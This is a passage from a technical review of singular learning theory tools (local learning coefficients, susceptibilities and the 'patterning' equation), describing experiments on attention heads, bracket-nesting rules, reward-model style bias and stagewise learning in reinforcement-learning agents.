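In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement by varying only one head's weights at a time and calculating the loss on data they chose. They grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had established separately. In the second layer, the heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more short sequences, while those with lower LLCs followed simple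 rules such as induction.

The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the training data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and checked by switching off each head in turn. As expected, switching off that head did the most damage in passages full of punctuation and special characters. This is good evidence that the head matters more for code, but weaker evidence that code in the training data caused this, since they didn't train a model without code.

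### Susceptibility

A more direct measurement is how a network would respond if the data changed. Mix a small share $h$ of some other distribution $q'$ into the training distribution $q$:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

Then choose a property $\phi(w)$ of the network that depends on its weights. Its susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi$ changes as the mixing begins:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \Delta L\right]$$

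Here $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on $q'$ minus the loss on $q$. Mixing in the new data multiplies the posterior probability of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, up to normalisation, so settings that do worse on the new data than on the original data become relatively less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. The second equality lets researchers estimate the response from draws made on the original data, without retraining.

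*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies one attention head by varying only that head's weights, and defines $\phi$ as the resulting rise in average loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the average of $\phi$ as the head's "slack", or how far its weights can vary without doing much harm. The new data can be as small as a single token in its context, such as "Dalloway" after a second "Mrs". The table shows three invented draws for each of two heads, but real estimates use many more.

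| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average loss, both heads | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | |
| Change in loss on "Dalloway", head A | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.0019 |
| Change in loss on "Dalloway", head B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.0007 |

Damaging head A makes "Dalloway" less probable, so the head seems to help predict it. Giving the token more weight would reduce this head's slack. Damaging head B makes the token more probable, so that head seems to lower its probability, perhaps by raising that of another continuation. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression, with both measured after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

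They measured all 16 heads of the 3-million-weight model on 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's measurements separately to find the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and roughly separated the starts of words from their ends. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

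The next pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. The circuit's heads expressed repeated sequences and suppressed word endings, while the other heads did the opposite. This pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the same circuit in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. They recognised the circuit because earlier work had already found it, so the result is more a successful check of the method than a discovery.

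### From one circuit to hundreds of patterns

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, 780,000 in all, and measured every attention head's susceptibility to each token. After removing the response common to all heads, they linked tokens with similar responses. They found 510 clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

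Many clusters reflect what a token does in its context. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in different clusters from one used for formatting. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues explain this with a singular value decomposition of the probabilities of each next token given its context. In their account, each token follows its context because of a mixture of patterns, and its susceptibilities are the same mixture of the model's responses to those patterns, up to a constant. This is hard to test directly because the true probabilities are unknown. However, according to Gordon and colleagues, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the 3-million-weight model's responses to patterns such as induction start small and grow quickly as the model develops.

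As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. A cluster and a feature could match because both reflect the same regularity in the text, so the matches don't show that the two models compute anything in the same way.

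The clusters from Pythia-14M remained recognisable in the responses of larger models, up to 1.4 billion weights. But when Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. The drop probably reflects the method, since larger models presumably respond to more patterns. They suggest that one cause is that sampling is harder in larger models.

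The largest model with measured susceptibilities appears to be a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores answers for RLHF. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) measured how this model's loss on benchmark questions responds to each training example, but did not measure individual heads. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) measured the LLC in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Nobody has published either measurement for a frontier model.

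### A prediction about new data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to predict which data would make a task easier to learn. Their 15-million-weight transformer learned to fill in a 16-by-16 grid one square at a time. Every training example contained a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top. The examples varied in density, the chance that a square was filled before the path requirement was applied.

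The path breaks unless certain squares are filled. Hitchcock and colleagues used the susceptibility on only these squares to infer that sparser grids would teach the path rule better. They then trained new models on mixtures weighted towards sparse or dense grids, and the models given more sparse grids learned the rule faster. The method predicted only the direction of this effect. It also depended on the researchers knowing which squares mattered, because the susceptibility over all squares mostly reflected how well the model had adjusted to each density. It is harder to know what matters in human values or ordinary language.

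### How far to trust the measurements

SGLD can give inaccurate estimates without anyone noticing. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) estimated the LLCs of attention heads with different step sizes and found that standard SGLD might give plausible but inaccurate results. A version that adapts the step size for each weight was more consistent, and it failed with an obvious error when the steps were too large. The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the estimates only to show which of two heads has the higher LLC.

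Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the trained model. Pulling the draws toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this made the estimates reflect only the strength of the pull, so they instead restricted the draws to a region where the predictions barely changed.

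They had already used interventions to identify 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit for matching brackets. At the end of training, ranking all 144 components by their LLC estimates gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of switching each one off, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate within their region. Higher-order effects, which distinguish SLT from older measures, typically contributed about 0.03% at one representative setting. The estimate kept rising as they counted ever shallower directions, because no clear gap separated the directions that matter from the rest. A single number for the complexity of a large model's component is therefore hard to defend without stating the scale of the measurement. These results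 don't overturn the findings on small transformers, where other methods confirmed much of what the LLC suggested.

Even if measured without error, a susceptibility is only a local rate of change, describing how the posterior near one trained network responds to a slight shift in the data. For example, if a network trained on ascending lists has learned to pick the last number, posterior samples near its weights may include none that pick the largest. The measurement could then miss the solution that a new training run would reach if the data included unsorted lists.

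Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tests whether a network's response to a disturbance is reproducible. Truong took 114 checkpoints of small transformers learning modular addition and, for 200 steps, tripled the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. This was repeated three times per checkpoint with different random batches, each time alongside an undisturbed copy. After 500 steps, the effect on held-out loss varied much less between repeats than between checkpoints, with a reliability of 0.934. The effect became less reproducible over longer periods.

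He then tried to predict which checkpoints from separate runs would respond alike, using 15 measurements of their weights, representations and gradients. Adding these measurements improved the matching by 16.1% compared with using only loss and the overall size of the weights. But in 30% of trials, a placebo that shuffled the extra information between runs did at least as well. The same measurements did help predict how responses varied within a run, so information that helps track one network may not show that two networks are in the same state.

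Truong changed the training procedure, not the data, and did not test susceptibilities. But his first experiment suggests a check that susceptibilities mostly lack, because they are posterior averages and involve no further training whose results could vary. The percolation experiment is a small step towards such a check, because Hitchcock and colleagues changed the data, retrained and compared the result with their prediction.

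## Choosing training data to produce a given structure

Susceptibilities estimate how a network would respond to a given change in its data. A developer usually has the inverse problem of finding the data that will produce a particular structure. In *Patterning*, published in January 2026, Wang and Murfet solve this problem for small changes.

### The patterning equation

Suppose researchers list some measured properties of a trained network, such as the slack in each attention head, and call the list $\mu$. Let $dh$ be a list of small changes in how heavily each training example counts. The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each property and one column for each example. Up to a constant factor, the properties then change by

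$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

To reach a target, the researchers invert this relation:

$$dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. Among all the data changes that reach the target, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. For example, suppose a head's slack has a susceptibility of 3 to one example and 4 to another. A developer could raise the slack by 1 by increasing the weight of the second example alone by 0.25, which has a sum of squares of 0.0625. The pseudoinverse instead increases the first weight by 0.12 and the second by 0.16. This also raises the slack by $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$, but the sum of squares is 0.04.

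Reweighting the data cannot reach every target. If two heads both have susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to these examples, every reweighting changes both heads by the same amount. When the target is to raise only the first head by 1, the equation's solution instead raises both by a half. A singular value decomposition of $\chi$ pairs patterns in the data with patterns in the structure, and no reweighting can reach a target that has no overlap with any of those structural patterns.

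Other targets can be reached in theory but not in practice. The equation divides by the strength of each pair, so a pair with a strength of 0.01 needs a data change a hundred times the size of the target, which is no longer a small change. Dividing by small numbers also magnifies measurement errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that a good estimate of $\chi$ can have a poor pseudoinverse. A standard correction exists, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

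The experiments train new networks from scratch on the changed data, so they also test whether a response measured at the end of one training run predicts the outcome of another. The derivation does not guarantee that it will.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

The first test used the 3-million-weight language model in which Baker and colleagues had identified the induction circuit by its susceptibilities. The structural pattern that separates the circuit's heads from the other heads is paired with a data pattern that picks out tokens continuing a repeated sequence. To strengthen the circuit, the equation makes those tokens count more.

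Wang and Murfet scored the tokens in part of the training data on this pattern. They multiplied the loss on the highest-scoring tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with the multiplier gradually returning to 1 for lower-scoring tokens, and trained four models at each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely stopped induction heads from forming. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right tokens. Models trained with the normal multiplier of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with 4 often had three. The normal multiplier gave the lowest loss on the original data, and a multiplier of 0 also changed how heads responded to word endings and numbers.

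The direction of these effects is unsurprising, because removing the loss on repeated sequences removes most of the pressure to learn how to continue them. Someone who already knew about induction could have found such sequences with a simple text search, but Wang and Murfet did not compare their selection with the results of one. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, so the method is inefficient when people can already describe the pattern they want to find.

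### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second test is more demanding because it targets one of two algorithms that both fit the data perfectly. Small transformers learn to label sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not, using training data that leaves out one kind of sequence.

| Sequence | Correctly nested | Equal counts | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
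| `(()(` | no | no | yes |
| `))((` | no | yes | no |

A network can label every training sequence correctly either by checking how the brackets nest or by counting them. On the sequences left out of training, a network that checks nesting correctly outputs "no", while one that only counts brackets outputs "yes". Accuracy on these sequences therefore shows which rule a network has learned.

At equal loss, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC. To promote nesting, Wang and Murfet aimed to lower the LLC of the nesting solution by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and raise that of the counting solution by the same amount. They used six of the 30 networks that Li and colleagues had trained for a 2025 study: the three with the highest accuracy on the left-out sequences and the three with the lowest. For each of 1,024 training sequences $x$, they measured how giving $x$ more weight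 would change the LLC in the high-accuracy networks ($\chi^N_x$) and in the low-accuracy networks ($\chi^E_x$).

Write $a$ for the sum of the squares of all the $\chi^N_x$, $c$ for the same sum over the $\chi^E_x$, and $b$ for the sum of the products $\chi^N_x\chi^E_x$. The patterning equation then gives

$$dh_x = \frac{\varepsilon}{ac-b^2}\left[(a+b)\,\chi^E_x - (b+c)\,\chi^N_x\right]$$

If the two sets of susceptibilities have the same overall size, so that $a = c$, this reduces to

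$$dh_x = \frac{\varepsilon}{a-b}\left(\chi^E_x - \chi^N_x\right)$$

Each sequence's weight should change in proportion to the gap between its two susceptibilities. With three invented sequences, $a = c = 5$ and $b = 1$:

| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility at the nesting solution | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Susceptibility at the counting solution | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gap | −2 | +2 | 0 |
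| Change in weight | −0.5ε | +0.5ε | 0 |

Multiplying these changes by the first row of susceptibilities gives $-\varepsilon$, and by the second row $+\varepsilon$, as intended. Sequence 3 affects both solutions equally, so its weight stays the same.

Among the real sequences, two recognisable types had large gaps. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Adding more of them to the training data should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so favour counting. In "almost equal" sequences, such as `))()`, the two counts differ by two, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones partway through. Adding more of these should favour nesting. Both rules reject both types, so neither type shows which rule is right.

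Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new sequences of each type and built two new datasets instead of applying the calculated weights directly. They replaced over a third of the incorrectly nested examples in one dataset and about two thirds in the other. On each dataset, they then recalculated the LLCs of existing networks and trained 100 new networks.

| Training data | LLC of nesting solutions | LLC of counting solutions | Mean accuracy on left-out sequences |
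|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | rose, as intended | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" sequences | fell sharply | fell slightly, but should have risen | 0.497 |

The first result is impressive, partly because it would have been easy to guess wrong. All 100 networks trained on near misses learned to count, even though near misses look like good practice for checking nesting carefully.

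The second case is only a partial success. More networks learned to check nesting, and the LLC of the nesting solutions fell, as intended. But Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" sequences to make the counting solution more complex, and the sequences made it simpler. More networks learned nesting only because its LLC fell further. The learned rule therefore followed the LLC as expected in both cases, but in the second the data changed the counting solution's LLC in the wrong direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that describes small changes, which is plausible because the new sequences replaced two thirds of the negative examples.

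The method also required networks that already followed each rule, and the left-out sequences to tell those networks apart. A developer with those sequences could add some to the training data instead. Patterning would be more useful if susceptibilities measured on networks that people can tell apart also worked for cases they can't test, but the bracket experiment does not address this.

### Debiasing a reward model

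In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the equation to a bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. They learn this from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. In open datasets, the longer answer is marked better 56 to 63% of the time.

The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-weight language model, on 74,508 such pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers rewritten in plainer or more elaborate styles. The right answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. The original model scored 42.4% on Hard, worse than guessing.

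They then measured how each training pair affects the loss on each of the three groups. They aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, since a model that relies less on style should do worse where style points to the better answer. They used the equation to calculate a weight for each pair for retraining, and swapped the better and worse answers in the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights. In a second version, they set separate targets for each of five subject areas, 15 in all. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

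| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The 14.2-point gain on Hard is large but uneven. The chat score rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while the code score stayed at 29%. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark is a clean test on unseen questions.

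With three targets, accuracy also fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on one set of Easy comparisons. Each comparison in this set pairs a full answer with a short refusal to a harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Much of the drop came from 2,112 training pairs in which the better answer was more than twice as long as a refusal. The equation had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped more than a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard. An advantage of the method is that a developer can trace a failure to particular examples and test the explanation. The version with 15 targets mostly avoided this drop but did worse on RewardBench 2.

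Simpler methods remain competitive. SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2026, suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no retraining. Its best reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, though on a different model. Patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips to measure the susceptibilities, plus a retraining run for each target. However, the same data weights also improved other Gemma 2 models, adding 16.0 points on Hard for the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 for the 27-billion one. They added only 2.8 points on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

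Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting pairs by the difference in length alone. In a single run, this reversed the bias instead of removing it. The model scored 72.0% on Hard and 46.3% on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. But they scaled the weights steeply, from about −1.5 to 3.4, and acknowledge that less steep scaling might work better. They did not try filtering the same pairs with influence functions, an older way to estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions. That comparison would show more directly what the pseudoinverse adds.

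Better data can raise scores far more than patterning does, but curating it takes considerable work. Skywork selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, and a model with 8 billion weights trained on them scores 86.5% on Hard and 92.8% overall. A developer could still apply patterning to a curated dataset.

The theory contributed less here than in the bracket task. The researchers estimated that the changes were far too large for the linear approximation, so they used the equation only to choose a direction and found the strength by trial and error. They also targeted benchmark losses, averaged over the posterior near the trained model, rather than heads or circuits. The experiment therefore shows that the inverse equation can be useful in a large model, but not that the researchers produced a chosen internal structure there.

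### Agents that produce their own data

All these experiments used training examples that were fixed in advance, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning helps produce its own. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning.

They replace the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's average reward falls short of the best achievable. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. To estimate the regret of a candidate policy $w$ from $n$ episodes that other policies produced, they give each episode a weight $r_i$, which is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

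$$G_n(w) = \frac{r_1 g_1 + r_2 g_2 + \dots + r_n g_n}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is how far the reward in episode $i$ fell short of the best average from the same starting point. The posterior multiplies the prior by $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, and the free energy around a solution $u$ is again

$$n\,G_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the LLC of the regret. With limited experience, the posterior can therefore prefer a simple policy to a better but more complex one.

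The proof assumes that no episode's return can exceed the best average return achievable from its starting point. This holds in a maze without chance events but not in a card game, where even a poor player is sometimes lucky. The proof also takes the policies that produced the episodes as given, whereas in real training each policy depends on earlier episodes. The theorem therefore describes which policies the posterior favours for given experience, but does not determine what experience an agent will collect.

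Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the others. Across 25 runs, training typically passed through three stages, with regret falling and the LLC rising at each transition.

| Stage | What the mouse did | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
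| 2 | Headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

If training stopped at the second stage, the mouse would look competent when the cheese was in the corner but miss it in many other places. The data influenced whether this stage occurred. In some settings with fewer corner episodes, the mouse went directly from the first stage to the third.

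Elliott and colleagues propose using patterning in reinforcement learning, adjusting starting positions or rewards to favour a desired policy. They have not tried it, and they leave open how the posterior relates to SGD in this setting.

Other work shows that the agent's initial behaviour limits any such adjustment. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for producing a particular quotation. A model that never produced it beforehand did not produce it during training either, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned puzzle games from the recorded moves of an ideal player. When the researchers made switching to another option rare in those records, the models did not learn the value of switching during reinforcement learning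 and switched even less often. If a wanted behaviour never occurs, there are no episodes of it to reweight, so a developer would have to add examples earlier in training.

### Who chooses the target

In every experiment so far, the researchers knew what result they wanted, whether an induction circuit, the nesting rule or a reward model that ignores style. For the reward model, they still searched through several targets, and the first one they chose damaged the answers to harmless questions. For alignment, *Patterning* suggests targets such as having no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. Someone would first have to identify those patterns, and a model that met the target might fail to recognise other people's lies.

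The founders of Resolution, including Murfet, acknowledge this limit. They write that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model most, but not the settings, meaning how the model should behave. They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance by having two systems debate in front of a judge. But they expect those methods to have problems too unless researchers understand which rules of thumb a model is likely to learn from the training signal.
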